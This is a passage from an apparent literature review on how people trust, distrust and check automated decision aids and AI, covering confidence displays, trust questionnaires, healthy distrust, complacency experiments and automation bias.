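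Zhang and colleagues suggest that the same cases were hard for both people and the model. Participants averaged 65 per cent accuracy and the model 75 per cent. The model was more accurate at every level of confidence, so its low confidence never identified cases that people would have handled better. When the model was highly confident, participants mostly agreed with it already. The researchers tried to give some participants an advantage by withholding marital status, the most informative attribute, from their model, but this made little difference because the reduced model was almost as accurate. With only nine people in each of eight conditions, the experiment could also have missed a modest improvement.

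The researchers describe these results as better calibrated trust, but they measured only how often people chose or agreed with the model's answers. Participants may have formed one stable opinion of the model, believed its figures, and acted on them.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, measured trust separately. They had 131 students choose the best uninhabited vehicle for each of 200 missions, with an aid that was right 75 per cent of the time. About half the students also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they had learned meant 90 or 60 per cent. Their trust averaged 2.57 on a five-point scale, against 2.44 for the other students, but the difference was not significant. The two groups' accuracy was also practically the same.

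The students did use the labels, though. They accepted 91 per cent of the correct recommendations marked "highly confident" and 87 per cent of those marked "somewhat confident". They rejected 64 per cent of the wrong recommendations with the first label and 74 per cent with the second. The labels affected how willing they were to agree but did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. At these rates, they were correct on about 88 per cent of the highly confident missions. They would have been correct on 90 per cent if they had accepted every recommendation with that label, without having to check any.

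This comes close to showing that stated confidence can change behaviour while trust stays the same. But the students rated their trust only twice, once after each block of 100 missions, so we can't tell from the ratings whether they trusted the "somewhat confident" recommendations less when they saw them. Some researchers would call a momentary difference like this a change in trust with high temporal specificity. It seems simpler to call it a change in the expected accuracy of one recommendation, because the students had been told in advance how much the labels meant.

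Displayed confidence doesn't always make people follow an aid more, either. In Ma and colleagues' first study, which used nearly the same task as Zhang and colleagues', participants who saw the AI's confidence made more errors than those who didn't when the AI was right, and fewer when it was wrong. Ma and colleagues think seeing the confidence figures reminded people that the AI could be mistaken. The two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or in the calibration of their self-confidence.

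Experts may benefit more from such displays, as they are more likely to have knowledge that the system lacks. Tatasciore and colleagues cite an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter on pilots who had an aid for dealing with ice in flight. Pilots who saw the aid's confidence updated from case to case were less prone to automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability. But many of those who saw the updates reported always disagreeing with the aid when its confidence was low, so they rejected some correct advice.

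### A survey of knowledge workers

People who use generative AI at work must judge both its ability and their own, often without a correct answer to check against. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Hao-Ping Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University asked 319 knowledge workers, people whose jobs consist mainly of handling information, about both judgments. The workers gave 936 examples of tasks they had used generative AI for. Those who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own ability to do it reported more.

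Both relationships run in the direction that Lee and Moray's rule would suggest, assuming that people who leave more of a task to an AI also think less critically about the result. A single question about "confidence" would be of little use in such a survey, because a high score could go with either more or less reported thinking.

The survey can't show that either kind of confidence caused the difference. A worker may use AI to correct the grammar of an email, be rightly confident that it will do this well, and see nothing to think critically about. The type of task would then explain both answers. Causation could also run the other way, because examining an AI's draft closely may leave someone less confident in the AI and more confident in herself.

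Self-report is a reasonable way to learn how confident people feel, as there is hardly any other way to find out, but it is weaker evidence of how much critical thinking they do. A worker who skims a report may remember having checked it, and one who checks sources out of habit may not describe this as critical thinking. People who are sure of their own ability may also like to see themselves as careful. Researchers could test whether workers who report more critical thinking catch more mistakes by planting errors in AI drafts and counting how many each worker finds.

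## Distrust as low trust or as a separate attitude

A knowledge worker who checks every line of an AI's draft may distrust the AI, but she may also be confident in her own expertise or be using the AI for the first time. Researchers disagree about whether distrust is a low level of trust or a separate attitude that a person can have alongside trust. Research on AI has mostly not addressed the question. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites a review in which only 6 per cent of papers on human-AI interaction measured distrust.

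### Three meanings of "distrust"

Lee and See use "distrust" for trust that falls short of what a system can do, which this report calls undertrust. To tell whether a radiologist distrusts her aid in this sense, we have to know how good the aid is. Many questionnaires instead treat distrust as the low end of a trust scale, so her score depends only on her opinion of the aid.

Lewicki, McAllister and Bies (1998), in *Trust and distrust*, proposed that trust and distrust can coexist in one relationship. They were writing about people in organisations, and defined distrust as "confident negative expectations regarding another's conduct". Someone who distrusts a colleague in this sense fears what the colleague may do, suspects bad motives and wants protection. Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, explain that a person with high distrust expects harm, whereas a person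 with low trust only lacks an expectation of benefit.

| Case | Undertrust? | Low on a trust scale? | Negative expectation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aid finds 95 tumours in 100, and the radiologist expects 80 | Yes | No | No |
| The aid finds 50 in 100, and she expects 50 and fears that it will mislead her | No | Yes | Yes |
| She has never used the aid and has no opinion of it | Unclear, as she has no expectation to compare | Yes, if she marks a low number | No |

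In Lewicki and colleagues' account, distrust includes suspicion of bad motives, which doesn't suit software. Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, object that applying the account directly to AI would mean treating AI as an agent with intentions. They also discuss a definition by Schul and colleagues, in which distrust arises when people feel they can't take appearances at face value. Usually people have noticed a conflict of interest, but sometimes they only sense that the situation isn't normal. A radiologist could feel this way about a circle the aid has drawn in an odd place, without attributing any motive to the aid. In this report, distrust means an expectation that the system will fail, mislead or do harm.

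### Distrust and commitment

Hawley explains both trust and distrust in terms of commitment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates her view of trust with the example of someone who regularly brings too much lunch to work. A colleague might come to rely on the leftovers, but he doesn't trust her to provide them, because she has made no commitment to feed him. If he starts bringing his own sandwich, he no longer relies on her, but it would be strange to say that he distrusts her. In Hawley's view, we distrust people only if we think they have a commitment and we don't rely on them to keep it. In a review of Hawley's *How To Be Trustworthy*, Lewendon-Evans considers it distinctive that she uses commitment to explain distrust and non-reliance, since philosophers had paid less attention to these than to trust.

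The distinction is useful for decision aids. A radiologist who looks for broken ribs herself doesn't distrust the lung aid if the supplier designed it only to find tumours. She does distrust it if the supplier advertised rib detection and she looks because she expects the aid to miss fractures. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, so to tell them apart a researcher would have to ask her what she thinks the aid is supposed to do.

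On a strict reading of Hawley's account, if software can't make commitments, nobody can properly trust or distrust a decision aid. The obvious solution to this problem is to count the supplier's commitments, as Jacovi and colleagues do with their contracts. But suppose a company offers a free chatbot and warns that any answer may be false. A user who expects it to invent references seems to distrust it, although the company has promised nothing about references. Hawley could reply that offering a product as a source of answers creates an implicit commitment, whatever the warning. This is plausible, but it would let people easily find a commitment wherever they want to speak of distrust. *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* also argues against her account but suggests a way to fix it.

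### High trust together with high distrust

If trust and distrust are separate, a person can be high or low on each.

| | Low distrust | High distrust |
|---|---|---|
| **High trust** | The radiologist has seen the aid find many tumours and expects no serious errors, so she accepts its circles readily | She expects the aid to help her and also to mislead her at times, so she uses it and checks every circle |
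| **Low trust** | She received the aid this morning and expects neither help nor harm | She has seen it miss obvious tumours and circle healthy tissue, so she ignores it or reads every scan again |

The new user and the disappointed one could both get a low score on a scale that measures only trust. Scharowski and colleagues see telling them apart as an advantage of also measuring distrust, because the new user may need information and the disappointed one a better aid. However, a single dimension can also separate them if it has a neutral zone in the middle, with distrust below it and trust above. Paaßen and colleagues describe such a model, taken from a review by Basel and Brühl, in which people in the neutral zone are suspicious and look for more information. The new user would be in the neutral zone and the disappointed one below it.

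A radiologist who is high in both trust and distrust is hard to place on a single scale. Scharowski and colleagues give the example of someone who uses a chatbot to write poems, which it does well, but always double-checks its scientific references. They suggest this combination may be the most preferable, since both attitudes match what the chatbot can do. But the person trusts it for poems and distrusts it for references, which is an instance of Lee and See's functional specificity. Two positions on one scale, one for each task, would describe this without a second construct. The philosopher Ullmann-Margalit argued in 2004 that one can't trust and distrust the same person in the same matter at the same time.

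A better example of high trust with high distrust would involve a single function. Suppose that, over 1,000 scans, one aid's circles lead a radiologist to correct 30 mistakes and make 20 new ones, while another aid's circles lead her to correct 12 and make two. Each aid leaves her with ten fewer mistakes, but she has reason to expect both more help and more harm from the first. So her expectations of benefit and harm can vary separately, even when both concern the same circles.

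Having two expectations doesn't necessarily mean having two attitudes. A patient can know that a medicine works well and has bad side effects, and still have one overall attitude to taking it. The case for separate attitudes would be stronger if expected benefit and expected harm affected different behaviour. For example, expected benefit might determine whether the radiologist switches the aid on, while expected harm might determine how closely she checks it. According to Peters and Visser, Benamati and colleagues made a similar suggestion. They had used the intention to bank online as an outcome of both trust and distrust, but thought monitoring might be a more suitable outcome for distrust.

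Evidence of this kind is still scarce. Peters and Visser cite research in which a general disposition to distrust predicted perceptions of high risk better than a disposition to trust did. Scharowski and colleagues cite a brain imaging study in which trust was associated with activity in areas linked to reward and prediction, and distrust with activity in areas linked to intense emotion and fear of loss. The imaging result is suggestive, but expecting a gain and expecting a loss might engage different areas even if trust and distrust were opposite ends of one attitude. The debate began in research on organisations, and Peters and Visser report the criticism that work there on the two-dimensional view mostly repeats common-sense assumptions instead of testing them. Guo, Lumineau and Lewicki (2017) also say that the literature on distrust in organisations lacks coherence.

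### The twelve-statement checklist

Much of the evidence about automation comes from one questionnaire, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. They collected words connected with trust and asked people how closely the words were related to trust and to distrust. They then grouped the words and wrote twelve statements from the groups. Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system", and seven express trust, such as "The system is dependable". Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely").

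Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposites because ratings for the two had correlations of −.95 to −.96. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* describes the original scoring, in which researchers reverse the five distrust answers and add up all twelve.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look because they come from ratings of words. People agree that "loyalty" suggests trust and "betrayal" suggests distrust, which shows that the words have opposite meanings. But a person might still both trust and distrust a system, just as a day can have both sun and rain. To find out, researchers need to ask individuals about a system.

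Scharowski and colleagues did this in a preregistered experiment with 1,485 people in the United States, who watched videos of AI systems. In one pair of videos, a self-driving car either drove safely through a city or appeared not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing. In the other pair, a chatbot either answered simple questions correctly or made false claims, such as that 50 is bigger than 5,000. Each participant watched one video of the car and one of the chatbot, with one system performing well and the other badly, and completed the checklist after each video.

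The researchers then used confirmatory factor analysis, which tests how well a predefined grouping of the statements reproduces the pattern of answers. They compared a model with one factor for all twelve statements to a model with separate factors for trust and distrust.

| Measure of fit | Researchers' criterion | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA | Below .06 | .157 | .103 |
| SRMR | .08 or lower | .085 | .051 |
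| CFI | .95 or higher | .887 | .952 |

Two factors fit clearly better than one, but they still miss the RMSEA criterion by a wide margin. The analysis is therefore good evidence against one factor and weaker evidence that two are enough. Spain and colleagues also favoured two factors in an earlier study of automation, and *Psychometric properties of the Chinese version* reports that two factors fitted best for a translated checklist tested on samples of 310 and 508 adults.

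Trust and distrust scores correlated at −.70 in Scharowski and colleagues' experiment. Random error explains little of the gap between this and a perfect −1, since correcting for it would give only about −.77. Combining ratings of good and bad systems made the correlation more negative. Judging by the published means and standard deviations, it was only about −.46 among people who had watched the same video. Many people who gave a system a fairly low trust score must therefore have given it only a moderate distrust score.

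Some researchers still combine trust and distrust ratings into a single score. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* averaged all twelve ratings and reports a Cronbach's alpha of .94, but a high alpha doesn't establish that the ratings measure a single construct. Scharowski and colleagues found alphas of .94 for the seven trust statements and .88 for the five distrust statements. Together with the correlation of −.70 between the two sets, these figures imply that all twelve statements would also have an alpha of about .94 in their data, even though two factors fit those data better.

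Scharowski and colleagues advise researchers to report trust and distrust scores separately and never as a total. This seems sensible because it avoids discarding information, but their experiment did not separate the two constructs in the way that would matter most. The bad chatbot scored 2.6 points lower on trust than the good one and 2.5 points higher on distrust. For the car, the differences were 2.0 and 2.1 points. Failures changed both scores by almost the same amount, as they would if the two scales measured a single attitude in opposite directions.

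### Statements with negative wording

The two factors may reflect only how the statements are worded. All the distrust statements on the checklist are unfavourable and all the trust statements are favourable, so the effects of content and wording can't be separated. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that respondents may overlook or misread negatively worded statements, and that wording has produced misleading factors in questionnaires about usability and the appearance of websites.

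Habits of answering could have the same effect. Suppose two radiologists have the same opinion of an aid, but the second tends to give higher ratings on any question. The first gives it 4 for "dependable" and 3 for "deceptive", while the second gives it 5 and 4. The second seems both to trust it more and to distrust it more. With enough such people in a sample, the correlation between trust and distrust will move away from −1, and a factor analysis may find two factors where there is only one attitude.

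Scharowski and colleagues reply that there are theoretical reasons to distinguish trust from distrust, whereas there are none for a similar distinction within usability. These reasons justify testing for two constructs, but they aren't evidence that the test found them, because critics doubt the theory itself. Scharowski and colleagues also cite the two scores' different correlations with emotions. Trust correlated at .41 with positive feelings and −.32 with negative ones, while distrust correlated at −.17 and .46. They argue that if distrust were merely reversed trust, these correlations would differ only in sign.

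A habit of giving high ratings would produce this pattern too. The questionnaire about feelings also asked for ratings from low to high, so the habit would make all four correlations more positive, strengthening the two positive ones and moving the two negative ones towards zero. In these data, each positive correlation is stronger than its negative counterpart. The emotional difference may still be real, but this result doesn't establish it.

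Repeating the analysis in other languages or with other systems won't help as long as the statements keep the same wording. Researchers would need to vary content and wording separately:

| | Affirmative | Negated |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust** | I expect the aid to help me | I don't expect the aid to help me |
| **Distrust** | I expect the aid to mislead me | I don't expect the aid to mislead me |

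If wording produces the factors, answers to the two affirmative statements will share some variation that answers to the negated ones lack, and a model that accounts for wording will need only one other factor. If trust and distrust are separate attitudes, answers will still group by content after researchers account for wording.

An experiment could then test whether trust and distrust respond to different events. One group might use an aid that often corrects their mistakes and often misleads them, while another uses an aid that rarely does either. If trust and distrust are separate expectations, the first group should report more of both. If they are a single attitude, both groups should score about the same on the scale, provided the benefits and harms balance out. Scharowski and colleagues also suggest testing whether high distrust predicts reliance better than low trust does.

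### Trust and distrust on Reddit

Posts in which people discuss AI in their own words avoid this problem, because they aren't responses to fixed statements. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 230,000 Reddit posts on generative AI from 39 communities, dating from November 2022 to June 2025. Five people first labelled each post in a sample as expressing trust, distrust, both or neither, and the language model GPT-5.1 then labelled the whole collection.

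The model classed 31 per cent of the posts as trust, 26 per cent as distrust, 41 per cent as neither and only 1 per cent as both. The last figure may be too low, because in a test against the human labels the model recognised only 15 per cent of the posts that expressed both, and half of the times it gave this label it was wrong. If these rates held for the whole collection, about 4 per cent of posts would express both. This estimate is very rough, as the test included only about 13 such posts. The researchers had also discarded posts on which fewer than three of the five people agreed, and these may well have included mixed posts.

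A single post is also weak evidence of whether its writer both trusts and distrusts a chatbot. Someone who praises a chatbot's poems in one post and complains about its invented references in another may hold both attitudes without writing a mixed post. Mixed posts may be rare more because of how people write on Reddit than because of what they think.

Pessianzadeh and colleagues define distrust much as Lewicki and colleagues do, as active suspicion and negative expectations. Yet one of their examples is a complaint that GPT-4 has become slow and fails with an error, which sounds more like disappointment. Nearly nine in ten of the posts labelled as distrust, or as both trust and distrust, mentioned unreliability, while about one in six mentioned malevolence. Trust posts similarly concerned competence far more than good intentions. Writers thus seem to have trusted or distrusted AI mostly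 for opposite reasons, which fits the view of trust and distrust as a single dimension rather well. However, the researchers had chosen largely opposite categories to begin with, such as reliability and unreliability, so their scheme favoured this result. Most posts of either kind drew on personal experience, but distrusting ones referred more often to the companies responsible for AI.

### Healthy distrust

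Some researchers want people to distrust AI more, at least where distrust is warranted. Peters and Visser start from the aim of appropriate trust, which means trusting an aid when it is right and not when it is wrong. They argue that "not trusting" is ambiguous. A radiologist who does not trust an aid on a scan of scarred lungs might merely expect no help from it, or she might suspect that it has circled the wrong areas and examine them closely. Lowering her trust in general would make her accept fewer wrong circles, but also fewer correct ones. Peters and Visser therefore recommend combining trust with a healthy amount of distrust, by which they mean being critical of the aid's output without rejecting the aid.

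They think this could help explain why studies disagree about whether explanations of an AI's output increase trust. An explanation may show that a correct answer rests on good reasons, but it may also reveal that an answer is wrong. If a radiologist learns that the aid circled a region because of a mark left by the scanner, she has a reason to reject that circle. Her trust in the aid might fall, stay the same, or even rise because she can now check its work. A researcher who measured only trust could easily miss that the explanation had helped her spot the error.

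Psychological experiments give some evidence that distrust can help. Peters and Visser cite studies in which suspicion increased creativity or improved memory, and Paaßen and colleagues cite one in which distrustful people did better than trusting people in unusual environments, where routine strategies worked less well. These studies mostly concern distrust between people or a general state of mind, so they show at most that similar benefits are possible with decision aids. Mayo, whose work Paaßen and colleagues discuss, calls a distrustful mindset a "double-edged sword" because it also leads people to disbelieve correct information. She recommends pausing to consider whether information is accurate before accepting or rejecting it, but notes that this helps only people who know enough to judge.

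In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) tried to induce distrust to test whether it improves people's use of AI advice. Participants classified images with simulated AI advice that became worse for part of the session. Some were told to remain sceptical and review each piece of advice, while others received a neutral instruction. The researchers measured performance, trust and distrust, and used signal detection theory, from which the measure *d*′ comes.

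An invented example shows why that theory is useful here. Suppose a doctor makes 100 yes-or-no decisions with an aid that is right in 80 of them. At first, she accepts 72 of the 80 correct recommendations and rejects 5 of the 20 wrong ones, so she makes 77 correct decisions. After an instruction to be sceptical, she accepts 60 correct recommendations and rejects 10 wrong ones. She now catches twice as many of the aid's errors but makes only 70 correct decisions. Her ability to tell good advice from bad, measured by *d*′, has hardly changed (about 0.6 before and 0.7 after). She has mainly become less willing to accept any advice. Healthy distrust would have to increase *d*′ noticeably to be more than a reduced willingness to accept advice.

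A warning may make people look harder for an AI's errors without giving them a much worse opinion of it. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified samples with help from a biased AI, and the paper's title reports that the warning reduced how much of the bias they acquired. In one experiment, 93 per cent of those warned said afterwards that they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6 per cent of the others. But the two groups' estimates of how often the AI was wrong, 24.4 and 20.5 per cent, did not differ significantly. People told to expect errors may also be more willing to report seeing them.

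*Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction* proposes visual attention as another indicator, since people who suspect an error might look at it differently. In its first experiment, participants paid more attention to images that were easier to categorise, contrary to the researchers' hypothesis. Attention to a suspicious circle could therefore reflect how easy the image is to read as well as what the viewer thinks of the aid.

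A sceptic could argue that well-calibrated trust already provides everything that healthy distrust is meant to add. A radiologist who knows that the aid finds 95 of every 100 tumours in otherwise healthy lungs, but only 60 of every 100 in scarred ones, has reason to examine scarred lungs more closely. Her expectations are accurate and have high resolution and specificity, and calling the lower ones "distrust" adds no information. Paaßen and colleagues suggest that people who oversee AI need some distrust because they must anticipate failures, but anyone who trusts an aid to be right 95 per cent of the time already expects it to be wrong 5 per cent of the time.

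This objection works if healthy distrust means expecting errors. Peters and Visser could reply that knowing an aid's error rate doesn't ensure that anyone looks for the errors. That is true, but a person might also look for them out of habit or professional duty, so the need for checking doesn't show that she needs to distrust the aid.

Paaßen and colleagues' own account is harder to reduce to calibration, because it isn't mainly about accuracy. They define healthy distrust as a careful or negative stance, partly rational and partly emotional, towards a particular way of using AI in its social setting. They imagine a health insurer that uses an AI system to estimate customers' risk of illness and raises their premiums accordingly. Even if independent agencies certified the system and a customer knew exactly how accurate it was, she could still distrust its use, because the insurer profits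 from high estimates or because she thinks a machine shouldn't make such decisions at all.

Her distrust seems directed at the insurer and its practice more than at the software's output. She can therefore still have calibrated trust in the software, much as a user can trust a chatbot's poems and distrust its references. Paaßen and colleagues also concede that they chose the word "distrust" partly for rhetorical effect, to counter a literature that treats only trust as desirable.

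Paaßen and colleagues argue that people can distrust one thing only by trusting another. A doctor who rejects an AI's diagnosis relies on her own experience with the disease, while a computer scientist with no medical training might reject the same diagnosis because she recognises a fault in the image. Someone with neither kind of knowledge may feel uneasy but be unable to say which results to question. Even well-founded distrust may have no visible effect if workplace rules require people to follow the system.

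## Complacency as insufficient checking

Complacency means checking an automated system less than the situation warrants. A radiologist who glances at the circles an automated aid has drawn on a lung scan and then signs the report may be complacent, but we can't tell without knowing how much checking the scan warranted. The definition doesn't depend on whether she trusts the aid, feels pleased with herself or is in a hurry.

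### From incident reports to the laboratory

In ordinary English, complacency is close to smugness. *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations by the consultancy Aerossurance, traces the word to the Latin for "to please" and notes that people often use it much like "over-confidence". Aviation researchers gave it a more technical meaning in the 1970s, when NASA began collecting confidential incident reports from pilots and air traffic controllers. The analysts who sorted these reports defined complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance, based on an unjustified assumption that the system is in a satisfactory state. This definition combines a feeling, a lapse in behaviour and an unjustified belief. An exhausted pilot may stop watching the instruments without feeling self-satisfied or assuming that all is well.

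Later writers often treated complacency as an excess of trust. In *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, a review for the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, Kelly, Boardman and colleagues (2003) list trust among the factors designers must get right and add that neither mistrust nor complacency is desirable. This puts complacency at the opposite end of a scale from mistrust, where one would expect overtrust.

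Analysts can't use incident reports to tell whether crews who had incidents checked their instruments less than other crews, because the reports only cover cases where something went wrong. A crew that ignored a gauge on a hundred uneventful flights will probably never appear in them.

### Constant and variable reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) ran two laboratory experiments for *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, with 40 participants in all, using a flight simulation on a personal computer. In the main experiment, participants had to keep a drifting target centred by hand, manage the fuel in a set of tanks, and supervise engine gauges, all at the same time. An automated routine detected and corrected malfunctions shown on the gauges, but it sometimes failed, and participants then had to notice the malfunction and respond themselves.

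Each participant completed four 30-minute sessions. For some, the routine's reliability stayed constant, either high (it caught 87.5 per cent of malfunctions) or low (56.25 per cent). For the others, it alternated between these levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability detected about 33 per cent of the routine's failures on average, compared with 82 per cent for those with variable reliability.

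In the other experiment, participants supervised only the gauges. They detected failures very efficiently, and did so equally well whether the routine's reliability was constant or variable. This rules out the simplest account of complacency, that working with steady automation is enough to make people inattentive. It also counts against boredom as an explanation, since watching only gauges ought to be duller than doing three tasks at once. People missed failures when other tasks competed for their attention.

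Parasuraman and colleagues called the effect "complacency", in quotation marks, and related it to operators' attitudes towards automation. Trust does not easily explain why participants with constant automation checked less, since some of them used a routine that missed nearly half of all malfunctions and so had little reason to trust it. How consistent the routine was seems to have mattered more than how reliable it was, perhaps because each drop in reliability reminded the variable group that the routine could fail. In their later review, Parasuraman and Riley listed consistency and reliability separately among the influences on monitoring, along with workload.

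The detection rates don't show how often participants looked at the gauges. A participant who looked regularly but at the wrong moments would get the same score as one who never looked. The scores are also coarse. If 16 malfunctions occur in ten minutes and the routine catches 14, the participant has only two left to notice, and missing one halves the score for that period.

### How much checking is enough

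Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and complacency*, objected that a missed failure does not show complacency unless we know how often an ideal observer would have checked. A person with several displays can attend to only one at a time, so even someone who divides her attention optimally will miss a gauge that drifts for a few seconds while she is looking at something more urgent. On their account, people are complacent only if they check less often than is optimal. Aerossurance quotes their further complaint that calling operators complacent blames them for failing to detect signals, when the fault may lie in the design of the system.

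Suppose that checking one of an aid's outputs takes two minutes and always reveals any failure, while a missed failure adds 500 minutes of work later. If the aid fails with probability *p*, skipping the check adds an average of *p* × 500 minutes, so checking is optimal only if *p* is greater than 2/500, or one in 250.

| The aid fails in | Cost of checking all of 1,000 cases | Average cost of checking none |
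|---|---|---|
| 1 case in 1,000 | 2,000 minutes | 500 minutes |
| 1 case in 250 | 2,000 minutes | 2,000 minutes |
| 1 case in 100 | 2,000 minutes | 5,000 minutes |

If an aid's failure rate is one in 1,000, a person who never checks it is doing the right thing by this standard. She still has about a 63 per cent chance of missing at least one failure in 1,000 cases, and an investigation would then find that she hadn't checked. If the failure rate is one in 100, a person who never checks is complacent, but he has about a 60 per cent chance of getting through his first 50 cases without a failure, and nobody would then have reason to investigate him. Judging people by whether they missed a failure can therefore blame the first person and clear the second.

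How often an aid must fail before checking is worthwhile depends on how many failures the check reveals. A check that reveals only half of all failures prevents half as much damage as one that reveals them all, so it is worthwhile only when the aid fails more than once in 125 cases. Outputs that are hard to verify can therefore be less worth checking than others, even when they are wrong just as often.

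An aid may also fail more often on some cases than on others. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 scans show scarred lungs, and that the aid fails once in 50 scans on those and once in 1,800 on the rest. It then fails 2.5 times in 1,000 scans on average, which is below the break-even point. If the radiologist checked none of the scans, she would lose 1,250 minutes to missed failures, and checking all of them would take 2,000. Checking only the scarred lungs would take 450 minutes in total (200 for the checks and 250 for the failures missed elsewhere). Someone who only counted her checks would see that she had skipped nine scans out of ten, and might wrongly call her complacent.

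The calculation assumes she knows the failure rates, which may change when the supplier updates the software. Someone who never checks will learn of the change only when a failure does damage, so a few checks are worth making for the information alone. The calculation also assumes that the person who saves time by not checking is the one harmed by a failure. In a hospital, the radiologist saves the two minutes, but a missed tumour harms the patient, and that harm is far worse than 500 minutes of work. If we valued it at 50,000 minutes, checking would be worthwhile even at one failure in 20,000.

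The same reasoning helps explain the 1993 results. Participants who had only the gauges to supervise could look at them constantly without neglecting anything else. When they had three tasks, each look took time away from the target and the fuel tanks. Whether they looked too seldom depends on how many seconds of poor tracking it was worth accepting to avoid missing a malfunction, which can't be determined from detection rates alone. It would be more persuasive evidence of complacency if participants whose routine often failed looked at the gauges no more than those whose routine rarely did.

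### Recording what people check

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) measured checking directly. Their 24 participants supervised a simulated process control system using an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended how to deal with them. Before accepting a diagnosis, participants could call up the readings that would confirm or refute it, and the researchers recorded how much of this information each person looked at. This measure works even when the aid doesn't fail, because people can check correct diagnoses as well as wrong ones.

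Participants generally verified less than they needed to. Those who followed a false diagnosis from the aid tended to have verified little. Insufficient checking made this error more likely, but some participants who verified little did not make it. During training, one group experienced rare failures of the aid, while the other was only told that failures might happen. The first group checked more afterwards, though still not completely.

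Such training may make people more careful only about the kind of failure they have experienced. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, repeated the comparison with a different kind of failure. During training, some of the 24 participants saw the system miss a fault and sound no alarm. They were later less complacent about the alarm and made fewer errors of omission. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly than the other participants did, and were just as likely to follow false ones. In Muir and Moray's pump experiments, by contrast, distrust of one function had spread to another function of the same component. Ratings of trust may spread more easily than habits of checking. This suggests that hospitals should show radiologists both missed tumours and false circles during training, because experience with one may not prepare them for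 the other.

Drnec and colleagues describe a similar pattern in research on alarms. When an alarm often fails to sound, people monitor the process more closely, so they rely less on the alarm's silence. Frequent false alarms mainly reduce compliance, because people take time to verify each alarm before responding.

Recording what people check is a clear improvement on counting missed failures, but it doesn't fully answer Moray and Inagaki's objection. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey used complete verification as their standard, but if checking every reading took time from other work, it may have been best to check only some. The difference between the two training groups also doesn't prove that either was wrong. People who had seen the aid fail probably expected more failures than people who had only heard about them, and each group may have checked a reasonable amount given what it expected.

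### Complacency as a folk model

In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) used complacency as their main example of a folk model, an everyday explanation that researchers have adopted as if it were science. They argued that folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large construct down into measurable parts. They also thought that folk models cannot be falsified, and that people easily extend them to situations they were never meant to describe.

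Suppose an accident report says that a crew failed to notice a loss of altitude because they had become complacent. If the only evidence of complacency is that they failed to notice, the explanation is circular. According to SKYbrary, a reference website on aviation safety, an investigator who replaces "human error" with "complacency" still hasn't explained anything. An investigator can also apply the label to almost any accident, calling a crew complacent about the autopilot if they looked at the altimeter too seldom, or complacent about reading the altimeter if they looked but misread it.

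Dekker and Hollnagel recommended that researchers focus less on uncertain, inferred states of mind and more on characteristics of performance. In 2015, Dekker added an ethical argument. He wrote that investigators count these inferred states among the causes of accidents, and that practitioners are accused in court of having "lost situation awareness" (an accurate grasp of what is going on around them). He thought researchers shared the responsibility for making these accusations possible.

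Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 with a defence of three constructs: situation awareness, mental workload and trust. They argued that many experiments support these constructs, that researchers can measure them through behaviour, physiology and people's own reports, and that they are distinct from performance. Their argument doesn't automatically extend to complacency, since a good measure of workload doesn't show that complacency can be measured.

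Dekker and Hollnagel's charge of circularity applies to an accident report that infers complacency from the accident, but much less to the experiments on checking. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey could observe how much people verified before the aid gave a false diagnosis. They could then test whether people who had verified less were more likely to follow that diagnosis, and the prediction could have failed.

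They could fairly respond that the experiments follow their own advice. Information sampling is a characteristic of performance, and a researcher could report that someone opened four of the ten necessary readings without using the word "complacency". The word adds a judgement that four was too few, which needs the kind of standard Moray and Inagaki demanded, but it doesn't explain why the person stopped at four.

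### Attention and learned neglect

Parasuraman and Manzey proposed in 2010 that a person's general tendency towards complacency combines with properties of the automation, such as high and consistent reliability, to draw attention away from the automated task. This does the most harm when other tasks compete for attention, as in the 1993 experiment. The person then takes in too little of the information that would have revealed a failure.

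The neglect can sustain itself. If the radiologist skips the circles on a busy morning and nothing bad happens, she seems to learn that skipping them is safe, and she is more likely to do it again the next day. Because failures are rare, this may go on for months before she notices one. Noticing a failure makes her more likely to check, at least for a while, which fits the finding that people check more after experiencing failures in training.

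Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from their review that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that practice alone doesn't prevent it. They also distinguished paying attention to something from looking at it. In an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, participants still missed failures when the gauges were in the centre of the screen, near the target they were tracking. If people can look at a gauge without taking in what it shows, researchers may overestimate how much people check, even when they record eye movements.

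Dekker's 2015 article singled out this model as circular, because it links complacency to biased attention and a loss of situation awareness. The criticism would be right if researchers inferred each of these from the others, but an experimenter can gather separate evidence for each step by increasing the number of competing tasks, recording how people sample information and then introducing a failure. A stronger objection is that evidence of a shift in attention doesn't establish that it shifted too far, since Moray and Inagaki would recommend shifting attention towards tasks that need it more.

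### Automation bias

People who let an aid's output replace their own search for information can make two kinds of error, which Mosier and Skitka distinguished when they introduced the term "automation bias" in the 1990s. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the aid didn't prompt her. In an error of commission, she follows the aid's recommendation although other information shows that the recommendation is wrong.

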